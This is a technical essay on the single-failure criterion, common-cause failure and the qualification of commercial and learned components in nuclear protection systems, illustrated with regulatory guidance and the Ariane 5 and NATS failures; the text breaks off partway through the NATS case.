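# Common-mode failure and the single-failure assumption when learned components enter safety-critical systems

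## What does the single-failure criterion require, and what does it take for granted?

A protection system measures the state of a hazardous machine and acts when a measurement crosses a limit. In a nuclear reactor, the action is usually a shutdown. Engineers use the term "safety function" for an action like this that must happen to prevent or limit harm. Under the single-failure criterion, which nuclear regulators have applied since at least the early 1970s, a protection system must still perform its safety function after any one failure and everything that failure causes. Designers of aircraft and road vehicles follow related rules.

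An engineer can show that a design meets the criterion because the parts are familiar. Engineers know from long use and testing how a relay or a pressure transmitter fails, and roughly how often. A learned component, such as a neural network that estimates coolant flow from forty sensor readings, gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from a written specification. Its developers can freeze it before use so that it no longer changes, but freezing it adds no knowledge of how it fails. Whether such a part can be used in a safety-critical loop depends on what the criterion requires and on what engineers must know about a part before they can apply the criterion.

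### One demand, from sensor to shutdown

A pressurised water reactor might have four pressure transmitters on its coolant system. If a small pipe breaks, coolant escapes and the pressure falls. Each transmitter turns the pressure into an electrical signal, and a comparator checks that signal against a set point. When the signal drops below the set point, the comparator's output switches to "trip", the industry's word for a shutdown signal. The transmitter, its wiring, its power supply and its comparator form one channel, one of several redundant paths from sensor to decision. The four channels feed voting logic, which opens a set of breakers when at least two of them trip. This cuts the current to the magnets holding the control rods, so the rods fall into the core and stop the chain reaction.

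The reactor is then in a safe state, a condition that the system can maintain and in which the hazard is absent. (This is slightly simplified, because a shut-down core still gives off heat and needs cooling.) Under the US rules, as published in the eCFR, shutting the reactor down and keeping it in a safe shutdown condition is one of the functions that make equipment safety-related. An aircraft in cruise has no equivalent safe state because it cannot simply stop.

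Two-out-of-four voting is a compromise between false shutdowns and missed ones. If one channel were enough to trigger a shutdown, a single misreading transmitter could shut down the plant unnecessarily. If all four were required, one dead channel could block a needed shutdown. With two required, one false signal doesn't shut down the plant, and a needed shutdown still happens even if two channels fail to signal.

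How much harm a broken channel does depends on its failure mode, the way the failure appears at the output. For a trip on low pressure the main ones are these:

| Failure mode | Effect when pressure falls | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Reads too high | Channel stays silent | Comparison with the other three; calibration |
| Reads too low | Channel calls early or falsely | The false call |
| Stuck at its last value | Channel stays silent | Comparison, once the pressure moves; periodic test |
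| Late, for example from a clogged sensing line | Channel calls after it should have | A response-time test; ordinary calibration misses it |
| Absent, for example from lost power | Channel calls, because the comparator trips on loss of signal | The false call |

The table is possible only because someone has studied the parts. In a real plant, each would be a qualified part, meaning there is documented evidence that it performs its safety function under the conditions it must withstand, such as an earthquake or the steam from a broken pipe. An unqualified part may work just as well, but it lacks that evidence.

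### The rule and its clauses

The legal definition of a single failure, in Appendix A to 10 CFR Part 50 (the general design criteria for US nuclear plants), is any occurrence that leaves a component unable to perform its safety function. Several failures that result from one occurrence count as one. The engineering society IEEE states the requirement in Standard 603, on reactor safety systems, and interprets it in Standard 379. Safety systems must perform every function that a given accident calls for despite any single detectable failure, together with all identifiable but nondetectable failures, all failures that the single failure causes, and all failures and spurious actions that cause the accident or follow from it. *Assessing Regulatory Requirements and Guidelines for the Single Failure Criterion* (Basic and Vrbanic, 2015), a report to the Canadian regulator comparing national rules,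 gives the same elements as the usual content of the requirement.

Four channels easily satisfy the first clause. If one transmitter reads too high, the other three still work, and the vote needs only two. The analyst also has to consider the opposite fault, in which a part acts when it should not. Basic and Vrbanic quote an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) rule that counts spurious action as a failure mode.

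The criterion counts a failure and any further failures it causes as one. Suppose a short circuit in channel A's comparator sends a high voltage down a cable that also runs to channel B, and both go dead. Channels C and D remain, which is exactly enough. If the voltage also reaches C, the design fails the criterion, so designers keep channels in separate cabinets on separate power supplies and isolate safety equipment from everything else.

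Some failures are tied to the accident itself. A pipe break may spray steam on one transmitter and disable it. A harder case is when a failure in a channel starts the accident. Suppose the plant's ordinary control system also takes its pressure reading from transmitter A, and A begins to read too high. The control system responds by lowering the pressure. The real pressure drops towards the trip point, but channel A does not signal a trip because it still reads high. One fault has caused the event and removed a channel, and the criterion still requires the analyst to assume a further single failure, say in B. C and D can still shut the reactor down. A plant with three channels and two-out-of-three voting would have only one working channel left and would fail to shut down, so the fourth channel is necessary. It can also cover for maintenance, within limits. If technicians take channel D out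 of service and bypass it, the same sequence leaves only C, which is not enough. If they set D to "trip" instead, only one more trip signal is needed, and C can provide it.

The clause on nondetectable failures matters most for parts that nobody understands well. For example, each channel might end in two contacts in series, either of which can break the circuit. The monthly test opens both and confirms that the current stops. If one contact has welded shut, the other still breaks the circuit and the test passes. An engineer can identify this failure from the drawing, but no test, alarm or odd reading would reveal it. The criterion requires the analyst to assume that all such failures are present at once, in every channel, before adding the single detectable one. The design in this example survives because the second contacts in channels B, C and D still work after the one in A fails.

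If the monthly test instead injects an electrical signal downstream of the transmitter, it cannot show that the transmitter has become slow. A slow transmitter is then an identifiable but nondetectable failure, and it could be present in all four channels. The analyst must assume that all four transmitters are slow, so the design fails even before the analyst postulates a single failure. The designer can add a response-time test or change the hardware. Having four copies of the transmitter does not help, because the clause applies to every copy.

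In June 1973 (a date given in a later NRC letter on the guide's revision), the US Atomic Energy Commission, whose regulatory work later passed to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), issued a guide that conditionally endorsed the first version of Standard 379. IEEE now lists the 2014 edition of Standard 379 as inactive, under its process for standards not revised within ten years, and lists a guide numbered 379.1-2024 as active. The 2018 edition of Standard 603 remains active, and a revision is under way.

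### How an analysis runs, and which failures it may leave out

A single-failure analysis starts with one accident that the plant must survive by design and the safety functions needed to handle it. The analyst lists the equipment that performs each function, including power supplies, cabinet cooling and anything else the channels share, and records each part's failure modes and what would reveal them. The analyst then traces each failure to whatever it would disable along a cable, through a common supply or across a room. Next, the analyst removes the equipment that the accident itself would disable, assumes that every nondetectable failure is present, and counts what remains. The design passes if the function survives each postulated failure in turn. Otherwise, the designer changes it and the analyst starts again. Regulators decide which systems the criterion applies to. IEEE describes Standard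 379 as offering an acceptable method for the analysis without settling that question.

Regulators also accept that some failures are too unlikely to postulate, which makes evidence about a part very important. The NRC's *Application of the Single Failure Criterion to NuScale Power LLC's Inadvertent Actuation Block Valves* (2019), a staff paper for the agency's commissioners, describes a 1977 policy that was meant to achieve reliability "through the enforced provision of redundancy" and limited the analysis to components with "a credible chance of failure". For fluid systems, the policy distinguished active failures, in which a part that must move fails to move or moves when it should not, from passive ones, such as a leak or a blocked flow path. For the first phase of emergency cooling, the staff assume only the worst active failure.

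A check valve, which lets water through in only one direction, has to move to work. The 1977 policy nevertheless classed its failure to move as a passive failure, which the staff paper explains by the valve's long operating record and low likelihood of failure. In 1994 the staff began treating this failure as active in reactors whose safety systems run on weak natural forces such as gravity. Check valves mattered more in those designs, and experience suggested that they were less reliable than first thought. An applicant could still have the failure classed as passive by providing test data, or operating data from similar valves in similar service.

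NuScale, a company that designs small reactors, disagreed with the NRC staff about whether a new valve counted as passive. The spring-operated valve must close quickly at high reactor pressure so that the emergency cooling valves do not open too early. NuScale's accident analysis assumed that it would not fail. The company argued that the valve's closing function was passive, that a qualitative comparison with parts already classed as passive was enough, and that the 1977 policy required no reliability data. The staff wanted the analysis to assume that the valve could fail, because it had no operating experience and limited testing, might have to work in flashing steam and borated water, and had to seal fully.

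The commissioners decided the matter on 2 July 2019, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements Memoranda (SRM) for 2019 Commission Papers*. A later NRC document on lessons from the NuScale review quotes their direction to "apply risk-informed principles" where strict use of deterministic criteria is unnecessary. So a missing record does not automatically require the analyst to postulate a failure. But an argument from risk needs an estimate of how often the part fails, and for a first-of-a-kind part that estimate is in dispute. The staff's reading seems safer for components with even less history than a spring-operated valve.

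### What the method presupposes

The single-failure criterion produces a pass or a fail and gives no probability of failure. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) distinguishes deterministic regulation, which assesses safety without considering the probability of events, from risk-informed regulation, which does consider it. The criterion is deterministic, so two designs can both pass even if one is a thousand times more likely to fail when the plant needs it. IEEE (1995), a correction sheet to the 1991 edition of Standard 603, addresses this by requiring the designer to carry out a probabilistic assessment where there is reason to think that a design meets the criterion but misses its reliability requirements.

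The method also presupposes that analysts can identify failures in advance, because they can only trace the consequences of failures on their list. For relays and pumps the list comes from experience, but for digital equipment it was already doubtful before anyone proposed adding neural networks. NRC staff compared eleven published sets of failure modes for digital safety systems and merged them into one, which they judged useful for some design work and for analysing degraded performance in service, but possibly unsuitable for assessing whether a system is safe. According to a separate NRC research programme, the two standard techniques, failure modes and effects analysis and fault trees, have not proven effective at finding all the systemic causes of trouble in digital systems, such as unwanted interactions between parts that each work correctly.

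The NRC's draft *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025) explains that "predictable and repeatable" in Standard 603 means, in part, that a given set of input signals must always produce the same output signals. A learned component that is frozen after training could meet that part of the definition even if its developers could not say beforehand which inputs produce the wrong output.

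The criterion also assumes that tests reveal most failures. The rule about nondetectable failures covers only those that somebody has identified. A failure that is both undetectable and unidentified is left out of the analysis and can remain in the plant until an accident occurs. *Hidden Safety Systems Failures and their Contribution to Catastrophic Events* (English, Yunusa-Kaltungo and Palcic, 2025) examines two cases from the energy industry in which failures hidden from the operators contributed to serious incidents. The two cases show that this happens, but not how often.

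Finally, the count of surviving channels assumes that channels fail independently. Basic and Vrbanic point out that fire, flood and human intervention can each disable several channels at once. Although the legal definition treats several failures from one occurrence as one, in practice analysts apply it to failures they can trace from part to part. The same regulation handles the rest separately. According to an NRC policy paper, the introduction to Appendix A calls on applicants to consider "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" in protection systems. The NRC's *Item C-13*, an entry in its catalogue of open safety concerns, grouped together multiple failures that analysts cannot predict with the single-failure criterion. It first covered identical components in nearly identical conditions, and later added domino effects and sensors shared by control and protection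 systems.

### Common causes and the beta factor

Garcia, in *Nuclear Energy Agency's Consensus Position on the Common Cause Failure*, defines a common-cause failure as the failure of two or more structures, systems or components through a single event or cause. In a common-mode failure, they also fail in the same way. If water floods a room with four cabinets, one channel may read high, another may go dead and a third may keep working for an hour, so the failures share a cause but not a mode. If a technician calibrates all four transmitters against the same faulty gauge, all four read too high by the same amount, which is a common-mode failure.

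After the flood, operators can see that something is wrong because the channels disagree. Comparing channels catches most faults in a single transmitter, but it does not reveal the bad calibration, which leaves the channels in agreement.

Garcia's examples of causes in digital systems include overheating when ventilation fails, corrupted data that passes from one channel to the others, poor maintenance, cyber attack, and software or hardware faults shared by several channels. The IAEA's *Protecting against Common Cause Failures in Digital I&C Systems of Nuclear Power Plants* (2009) sets two conditions for failures of that last kind, which are that the same systematic fault must exist in several components and that an event must trigger it. The resulting failures count as concurrent if the time between them is too short for repair. Designers of older analogue systems could attribute common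 causes to slow processes such as corrosion and wear, which leave time to find one faulty channel before the next fails. Software does not wear out, but a latent fault can be present in every copy from the first day, and one set of input signals can trigger it in all of them at the same instant.

The beta factor is the simplest way to put a number on all this. It is the share of a channel's failures that strike every channel together. Suppose each channel has a probability p = 0.001 of failing to call when it should. Two-out-of-four voting fails when three or more channels fail. If the channels are independent, the probability of that is

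4p³(1 − p) + p⁴ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁹,

or about 4 in a billion demands. This figure is the system's probability of failure on demand, counting the channels alone and leaving out the breakers and rods.

Now let the beta factor be 0.05, so that one channel failure in twenty is of the kind that hits all four. The common part contributes 0.05 × 0.001 = 5 × 10⁻⁵. The independent part, with the remaining 95% of p, contributes about 3.4 × 10⁻⁹, which is too small to notice. The system now fails about 5 times in 100,000 demands, some 12,500 times as often as before. The same arithmetic for other arrangements gives:

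| Arrangement | Independent channels | Beta factor 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻³ |
| Two out of three | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Two out of four | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Two out of five | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

If channels fail independently, each extra one improves the result by a factor of several hundred or more. With a beta factor of 0.05, the improvement over a single channel is limited to a factor of twenty (one divided by beta), and the fifth channel adds nothing. Beta would have to be 0.000004 for the common part to be no larger than the independent part, which is 4 in a billion. At most four channel failures in a million could then have a shared cause, and it is hard to imagine a record of failures long enough to support that.

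p depends on testing. Suppose a channel develops a hidden failure once in 500 years on average, and technicians test it once a year. The failure goes undetected for six months on average, so the channel is dead about 0.001 of the time. If the annual test cannot reveal that failure, the chance that a given channel is dead after ten years is about 0.02, and the chance that three or more of the four are dead is about 3 in 100,000. This calculation still treats the channels as fully independent, yet the gap in testing raises the chance of losing three or more of them almost as much as the shared cause did.

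Test schedules have a smaller effect than common causes. *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023), from the 61508 Association, a functional-safety industry group, develops general formulae for voting systems that account for common causes, undiagnosed failures and the effect of testing all channels at the same time. In the four-channel example, simultaneous annual tests roughly double the figure for independent failures, to 8 in a billion, because all the channels are at their least reliable just before each test. The common-cause contribution is far larger, at 5 in 100,000.

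The four-channel system passes the single-failure analysis in both columns of the table, because any one channel can fail and three remain. The analysis does not supply the beta factor. Engineers can estimate it for familiar hardware from records of failures in service, but for a new design they largely have to choose it by judgement. If a channel's failures came only from a software defect present in all four copies, beta would be close to 1 and the four channels together would be about as reliable as one, which is why regulators have separate rules for shared software defects.

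## How do qualified protection systems take in parts that are not qualified?

Much of the equipment in a nuclear plant is unqualified. The system that holds reactor pressure steady during normal operation, the plant computer and many control-room displays come from ordinary industrial suppliers, and some of them share sensors or power supplies with the protection system. Engineers can keep such a part separate from the protection system and give it no credit, meaning the safety analysis doesn't rely on it. If they want the part to perform a safety function, they have to collect the missing evidence after buying it.

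### Separation and the isolation device

When the control system and a protection channel share a pressure transmitter, one fault can both start an accident and disable that channel. General Design Criterion 24, one of the US design criteria for nuclear plants, requires designers to separate protection from control so that the plant can lose a control component or a shared channel and still have a protection system that meets all its requirements for reliability, redundancy and independence. Designers may connect the two systems only in ways that do not significantly impair safety.

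A protection channel may legally share a transmitter with the control system. Designers usually put an isolation device in the cable that carries the signal to the control system, so that the reading can pass out but an electrical fault on the control side cannot travel back. Without the device, a technician who touched a 120-volt wire to the wrong terminal in a control cabinet could send that voltage into the protection channel.

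The NRC's *Guidance on Application and Qualification of Isolation Devices* (2016) classifies the isolation device as part of the safety system and calls for it to isolate without relying on non-safety power. The claim that a control fault leaves channel A unharmed depends entirely on this device. If it were an ordinary commercial part, the analyst would have to assume that it could fail along with the equipment behind it, and a fault in the control system could then reach the channel.

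To qualify an isolation device, engineers determine the maximum credible fault, which is the worst voltage or current that could appear at that point in the plant. This fault differs from plant to plant because it depends on neighbouring cables, possible short circuits and human error. A design analysis covers the range of faults and the variation between individual units, and a test confirms the analysis at the extremes. The tester applies the fault between the control-side terminals and from each terminal to ground, holding it until the readings settle, while instruments monitor the safety side for any distortion that would harm the protection system. The NRC staff also want the device laid out so that shattered parts, solder spatter and smoke cannot cross the barrier. Acceptable types include transformers, relays and optical couplers.

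Electrical isolation works regardless of what the control-side equipment does. It protects against a 480-volt fault from a computer running a neural network as well as it does against one from a motor starter.

Digital links need more than electrical isolation, because an insulated cable can still carry a harmful message. For example, if the protection computer sends its readings to the plant computer and waits for an acknowledgement before continuing, it may stall when the plant computer stops replying. In its 2025 draft guidance on safety systems, the NRC asks for independence of data communication as well as physical, functional and electrical independence. The draft cites a one-way hardware device as one acceptable way to close off electronic access to safety equipment. Such a device might be an optical fibre with a light source at the safety end and only a detector at the other, so that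 no software setting can reverse the flow of data.

A learned component that receives data over a one-way link can read every protection sensor and run any computation its developers choose. Sending data from the component to the protection system is harder to justify. The IAEA's *Design of Instrumentation and Control Systems for Nuclear Power Plants* gives special consideration to links that send data to a system of a higher safety class. If the protection system used a learned component's output to decide whether to trip, the component would become part of the safety function, and separation could no longer justify its use.

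### Associated circuits

An unqualified part can also affect a protection system through electrical cables. IEEE Standard 384 (2018) sets criteria for physically separating and electrically isolating redundant safety circuits. The 2005 revision of the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.75, which accepts the 1992 edition of that standard with conditions, uses the term "associated circuit" for a non-safety circuit that is not separated from safety circuits by an acceptable distance, barrier or isolation device. A circuit can become associated because its cables run too close to safety cables, or because it draws power from a safety supply or shares a safety signal.

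For example, a plant might power the computer for a learned diagnostic tool from the channel A supply, with no isolation device in between. The power cable is then an associated circuit of channel A, even though the tool has no safety function. The designer must not route this cable beside the channel B cables, because a fire or short circuit in it could then damage both channels. Older criteria in the NRC's files require designers to identify each associated circuit, keep it with its safety circuits or separate it the way they are separated, and hold it to the same requirements, such as limits on cable loading.

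The 1992 edition was inconsistent about whether an analysis could exempt a circuit from this treatment. Under one clause, a circuit remained an ordinary non-safety circuit if an analysis showed that it could not degrade the safety circuits, but the same circuit was still classified as associated under another. The NRC staff took the stricter reading, so a designer cannot use an analysis alone to reduce the separation and then treat the circuit as ordinary.

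### Giving a part no credit

A circuit breaker can isolate a safety power supply from the non-safety equipment it feeds. The NRC accepts this only if the breaker nearest the fault opens before any upstream breaker, which would also cut off safety equipment. The designer must show that this happens even when all the non-safety loads fault at once while every safety circuit draws its normal current. The plant must test the breakers at every refuelling. In licensing practice, the NRC also came to accept redundant safety-grade interrupting devices, again with periodic tests.

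Analysts have to allow for faults in every load at once, because nobody has shown that these loads fail one at a time. In the single-failure analysis, they postulate one independent failure among the qualified parts and can count on the rest to work. But they assume that an unqualified part does nothing useful in an accident, and separately assess how much harm it could do.

Suppose a learned controller sets the speed of a pump that feeds water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The analyst first checks that the protection system can handle every accident without the controller. The analyst then assumes the controller gives the worst possible commands, which might mean stopping the pump, driving it to full speed or swinging it between the two. The pump's maximum flow limits these cases. The analyst doesn't have to know why the network would command full speed,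 so the method suits parts that nobody fully understands. It is harder to apply when one controller commands several pumps and valves, because the analyst then has to cover combinations and sequences of commands.

Even with isolation devices in place, people can pass on an error. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), a consultancy report for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), puts AI tools in the lowest-risk group if they perform no safety function or the design keeps them from affecting one. Its examples are tools that predict maintenance needs, sort alarms or answer operators' questions. Even for these, Adelard wants a "tangible argument for non-interference". An advisory tool can mislead operators about a critical decision, and frequent false alarms can strain operators and other plant systems. Over time, staff may lose skills they no longer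 practise.

A plant can also come to rely on an unqualified part for safety without deciding to. If managers test the transmitters less often because a learned diagnostic tool indicates that they are healthy, any failures the tool misses will stay hidden longer. The safety analysis then depends on the tool, although no document credits it.

### Qualifying a part after purchase

Sometimes a plant needs a commercial part to perform the safety function itself. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) does research for the electricity industry. Its *Guideline on Evaluation and Acceptance of Commercial Grade Digital Equipment* (1996) explains that this was becoming common because suppliers were giving up their nuclear quality programmes, while widely sold commercial products offered more features and a longer operating record.

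Qualified protection systems take in unqualified parts through commercial-grade dedication. According to the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis, Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1402*, this process must give reasonable assurance that the item will perform its safety function, so that it counts as equivalent to one made under a nuclear quality programme. EPRI stresses that dedication only confirms the quality a product already has, and some products fail it.

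The plant's engineers begin with a complete set of requirements. From these they choose the critical characteristics, which are the properties that, once verified, give reasonable assurance that the part will do its job. They then verify every one of them, using any of four methods:

- special tests and inspections of the item
- a survey of the supplier's design and quality practices
- source verification, in which inspectors watch the work at the factory
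- the performance record of the item and its supplier

Suppose a plant wants to replace an old analogue transmitter in its low-pressure trip with a commercial model that contains a microprocessor. The NRC calls the microprocessor and its software an embedded digital device and does not accept it as strictly hardware. The transmitter reports pressure as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps (mA). A dedication plan might include these entries, with invented but plausible limits:

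| Critical characteristic | Acceptance criterion | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Model and software revision | The exact revision that the plant evaluated | Inspection on receipt |
| Accuracy | Within 0.25% of span across the range | Test of every unit against a reference gauge |
| Response time | 90% of a sudden change within 0.4 seconds | Test of every unit with its final settings |
| Resistance to earthquakes, heat and radio interference | Output stays within limits throughout | Laboratory test of sample units; inspection of the rest |
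| Output after a detected internal fault | Below 4 mA, so that the comparator trips | Test with simulated faults; design review |
| Protection of settings | No change through the signal wires | Test; design review |
| Software quality | Controlled development and a stable, low error rate | Survey of the maker; performance record |

Several of these entries come from features that an analogue transmitter may not have. Many commercial transmitters include an adjustable filter that smooths a noisy signal, but a strong setting delays the output. Many also let the buyer choose whether an internal fault drives the output to the bottom or the top of its range. The correct choice is the bottom for a low-pressure trip and the top for a high-pressure trip, which illustrates EPRI's warning that dedicating a device for one application does not by itself qualify it for another.

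Dependability, in the last row, takes the most work to verify. EPRI uses the term for properties, such as software quality, that engineers usually cannot confirm by inspection and testing alone. The plant's tests may never produce the conditions that trigger a latent software fault. For many digital devices, EPRI expects the plant to combine tests, a survey and the performance record. Source verification can't establish the quality of existing software because the software has already been developed.

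In the survey, specialists visit the maker to check how the software handles errors, whether it contains features the plant doesn't need, and how the maker controls changes. They also check whether each requirement can be traced through the design and code to a test. Makers don't always cooperate, since nuclear plants are a small part of their market. NRC slides published by Energiforsk, a Swedish energy research company, list getting access to design and test records among the extra difficulties of digital equipment.

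The performance record must be documented, sufficient, successful and relevant. Suppose the maker has sold 40,000 transmitters, but only 3,000 run the current software, and half of those use the same output and settings as the plant. The directly relevant record then covers about 1,500 units.

The amount of evidence needed depends on what the part does. In a worked example from EPRI, a utility replaces a control-room meter with a digital indicator that has one function and no configurable software, and thousands of which are already in use in other industries. The utility buys three, tests them and reviews their history, but does not visit the maker. In the next example, an indicator from the same product line also has a contact that starts a pump when the water in a sump rises. If the contact fails, radioactive water could spill, so the utility sends a survey team to the maker.

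Since November 2022, plants have also been able to show dependability with a certificate under IEC 61508, the international standard for functional safety. Regulatory Guide 1.250 endorses, with clarifications, the nuclear industry's guidance on these certificates (Federal Register, 2022). A certificate states a product's safety integrity level, a grade that sets how reliable a safety function must be and how rigorously its makers must develop it. In its regulatory analysis, the NRC expected plants to save money by relying on an accredited certifier's work on dependability. Plants must still verify the other critical characteristics, which the certificate doesn't cover.

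### The British route for smart devices

British engineers call a commercial instrument with embedded software a smart device. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a two-part case for using one. The first part, production excellence, is evidence that the maker followed good practice from specification to final testing. If that evidence has gaps, the plant operator does extra work to address them. For the second part, independent confidence-building measures, people independent of the maker examine the finished product.

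The pressure transmitter's maker might answer a detailed questionnaire about its development process and supply records to support the answers. Independent engineers might then analyse the code without running it, or feed the transmitter thousands of randomly chosen pressure histories and compare its output with the correct output. The more important the safety function, the more of this work the operator has to do.

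The American method uses much the same evidence. Its survey corresponds roughly to production excellence, and its tests to confidence-building. In the British version, the independence is explicit and neither part can substitute for the other. This seems sensible, because a good process can still produce a faulty product and tests can miss the fault.

For AI systems, Adelard suggests that ONR consider replacing this pair with property-based approaches, in which the developer claims specific properties for a component and supports each claim with evidence. Production excellence depends on agreement about what good production looks like, and Adelard judges that AI standards are not yet mature enough to be a solid basis for assessing deployed systems.

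### Related rules in other industries

Engineers often call software without adequate development records "software of unknown provenance". IEC 61508 gives three routes for reusing existing software in a safety function. The developers may have followed the standard from the start, an assessor may examine software developed in some other way, or the user may claim that the software is proven in use. A proven-in-use claim applies to a specific version with a restricted function. It requires documented operation in conditions close enough to the new ones, and demanding safety functions require a very large number of operating hours.

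The other two industries rely more on separation. Under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, freedom from interference means that a failure in one element cannot cascade into another and violate a safety requirement. If a learned program that recognises road signs shares a processor with the software that supervises braking, the engineers must show that it cannot overwrite the braking software's memory, use up its processor time or corrupt its messages. Freedom from interference covers only cascading failures. Two programs that cannot disturb each other may still fail together because both use the same faulty clock. ISO 26262 reserves the word "independence" for the absence of both kinds of failure.

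Aircraft designers use partitioning, in which an operating system gives each program its own region of memory and its own slices of processor time. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, the software that enforces the partitions must meet at least the assurance level of the most critical program it protects. A reactor's isolation device is classified as part of the safety system for the same reason. But a partition does not check whether data is correct, so if a flight-control program accepts an airspeed estimate from a learned component, the partition will deliver the estimate even if it is wrong.

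Sharing a processor also makes separation harder to prove, because two cabinets connected by a relay are easier to inspect than two programs on one processor. The 61508 Association (2023) describes industrial plants in which the control program and the safety program run in the same controller with only logical separation. Tools help keep the two apart, but demonstrating their independence is more of a challenge.

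### How far a neural network could get

If the neural network that estimates coolant flow from forty sensor readings only drives a display of plant efficiency, engineers can feed it data through a one-way link and give it no safety credit. If they want to use its estimate in a low-flow trip, the network has to go through dedication.

The physical characteristics cause no special trouble. The computer can go through the same earthquake, heat and interference tests as any other. The plant can identify the software revision by a checksum of the file that holds the network's weights (the numbers set in training), and can treat any retraining as a new revision that needs a fresh evaluation.

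Response time may even be easier to verify for a neural network than for conventional software. Many networks perform the same sequence of additions and multiplications for every input, so engineers can put a firm limit on the running time. EPRI lists predictable program execution, which a simple frozen network has, among the signs of quality in a digital device. Engineers can also check that the installed computer reproduces the output of the developers' original network to within rounding error.

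Accuracy is harder to test for the network than for the transmitter. The transmitter has one main input, and a technician can sweep the pressure through its whole range beside a reference gauge. Between two tested pressures, the output will almost certainly lie between the two tested values, because engineers know how the sensor and the conversion work. The network has forty inputs. Testing ten values of each would require 10⁴⁰ combinations, and nothing in an ordinary network ensures that its output between tested points stays between the tested values. Most accidents also have no reference gauge, so engineers would have to take the true flow from a simulation, and the test would show only that the network agrees with the simulation.

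The flow estimator has a clear overall requirement, such as an error below 2% in every plant condition on a defined list. Many proposed uses of learning have no such requirement. For example, developers may use training examples to teach a network to recognise abnormal vibration because nobody can write down what "abnormal" means. Adelard points out that when a model learns from data, only high-level requirements may apply directly to it, which makes failure harder to define. Tests can show that the network agrees with its examples, but they can't show that it meets a specification if nobody has written one.

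The survey has a similar problem. A team can usefully inspect how the developers collected data, controlled versions and kept test data apart from training data. But under EPRI's guideline, reviewers also trace the requirements through the software design and code to the tests. A reviewer can find the lines of the transmitter's code that limit its output after a fault, but usually cannot find the network's weights that implement "do not overestimate flow when a pump stops", because the same set of weights encodes every requirement.

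A performance record would help, but only if it came from the same weights, the same sensors and similar plant conditions. Low-flow accidents are rare, so years of successful operation would be almost entirely in conditions where the trip was not needed. EPRI's simple indicator passed partly because any internal fault would lead to one of a few external failure modes. The estimator's most troublesome failure would be a believable number that is too high.

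US regulations exclude from dedication any item that needs inspection during design and manufacture because the buyer cannot verify one or more of its critical characteristics afterwards. If accuracy in an accident is such a characteristic for the flow estimator, its developers would have to build it under a nuclear quality programme from the beginning. Inspectors would be present during training, but they would still need a specification to check the network against.

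## How can one unqualified part invalidate a single-failure analysis?

In a single-failure analysis, the engineer can assume just one failure only because the evidence makes it unlikely that two unrelated qualified parts will fail during the same accident. There is no such evidence for an unqualified part, which may have failed unnoticed months ago or may fail in the conditions the accident creates. The engineer therefore has to assume that the unqualified part has already failed, in addition to the single failure.

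Designers rarely provide enough spare equipment to absorb the extra failure. An emergency cooling system might have two pumps, either of which is enough. If both pumps are qualified, the system passes, because if one fails, the other still runs. But if the plant replaces pump A's controller with a commercial model that nobody has evaluated, the engineer must assume that pump A does not start and then also postulate a failure of pump B, which leaves no cooling. The new controller may be excellent, but nobody can still claim that the system survives any single failure, because that claim requires evidence that pump A works.

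A single-failure analysis treats an unqualified controller that works 99 times in 100 the same as one that never works, which can seem too harsh. An engineer who wants partial credit for the controller can make a risk-based argument, as in the case of NuScale's valve, but then has to justify a failure rate.

The analysis also has to assume that the part fails in the most harmful way. For a pressure channel, the analysis has to include a silent failure unless the engineer can rule that out.

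A part can be qualified for one set of conditions but not for another. In four of the five cases below, the equipment had passed its tests and was in approved use when it met conditions the tests had not covered.

### Identical software with identical input

The Ariane 5 rocket measured its attitude and motion with two inertial reference systems, each containing gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer. Their hardware and software were identical. One was active, and the other ran alongside it so that the main flight computer could switch over if the active one failed. This is sound single-failure design for faults such as a broken gyroscope or a dead power supply.

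The rocket's maiden flight, on 4 June 1996, ended after about 40 seconds. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software inherited from Ariane 4. One routine aligned the unit with gravity and true north before launch. It had no use after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because this had let the Ariane 4 launch team restart a countdown quickly after a late hold. The team had used the feature once, in 1989.

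During the flight, the routine tried to convert a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, whose maximum value is 32,767. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4 had, so the number did not fit and the unit's processor shut down. Linköping University's *Fel som leder till fel*, a teaching page that reproduces the Board's chain of events, says the backup unit stopped first and the active unit stopped one 72-millisecond data cycle later, for the same reason. The main computer had no working unit to switch to, and it interpreted a diagnostic pattern from the active unit as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket broke up.

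The hardware in both units was working correctly. Their specification required the processor to stop after any software error, because the designers had random hardware faults in mind and expected the backup to take over. Engineers had looked for conversions that might fail in this way and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to limit the processor's workload, believing that those values were physically limited or had a large margin.

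The Board judged that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the fault. Nobody ran such a test with the Ariane 5 trajectory because the project partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the unit's specification. The Board also saw a risk in assuming that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the unit. It recommended treating software as faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct, which is how a single-failure analyst treats an unqualified part.

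A British air traffic system failed in a similar way 27 years later. NATS, the company that runs most UK air traffic control, uses the system to extract the British portion of each flight plan and pass it to controllers. The system has a primary and a secondary computer, and on 28 August 2023 both stopped within about 20 seconds of receiving a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris (Civil Aviation Authority, *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure*, 2024).

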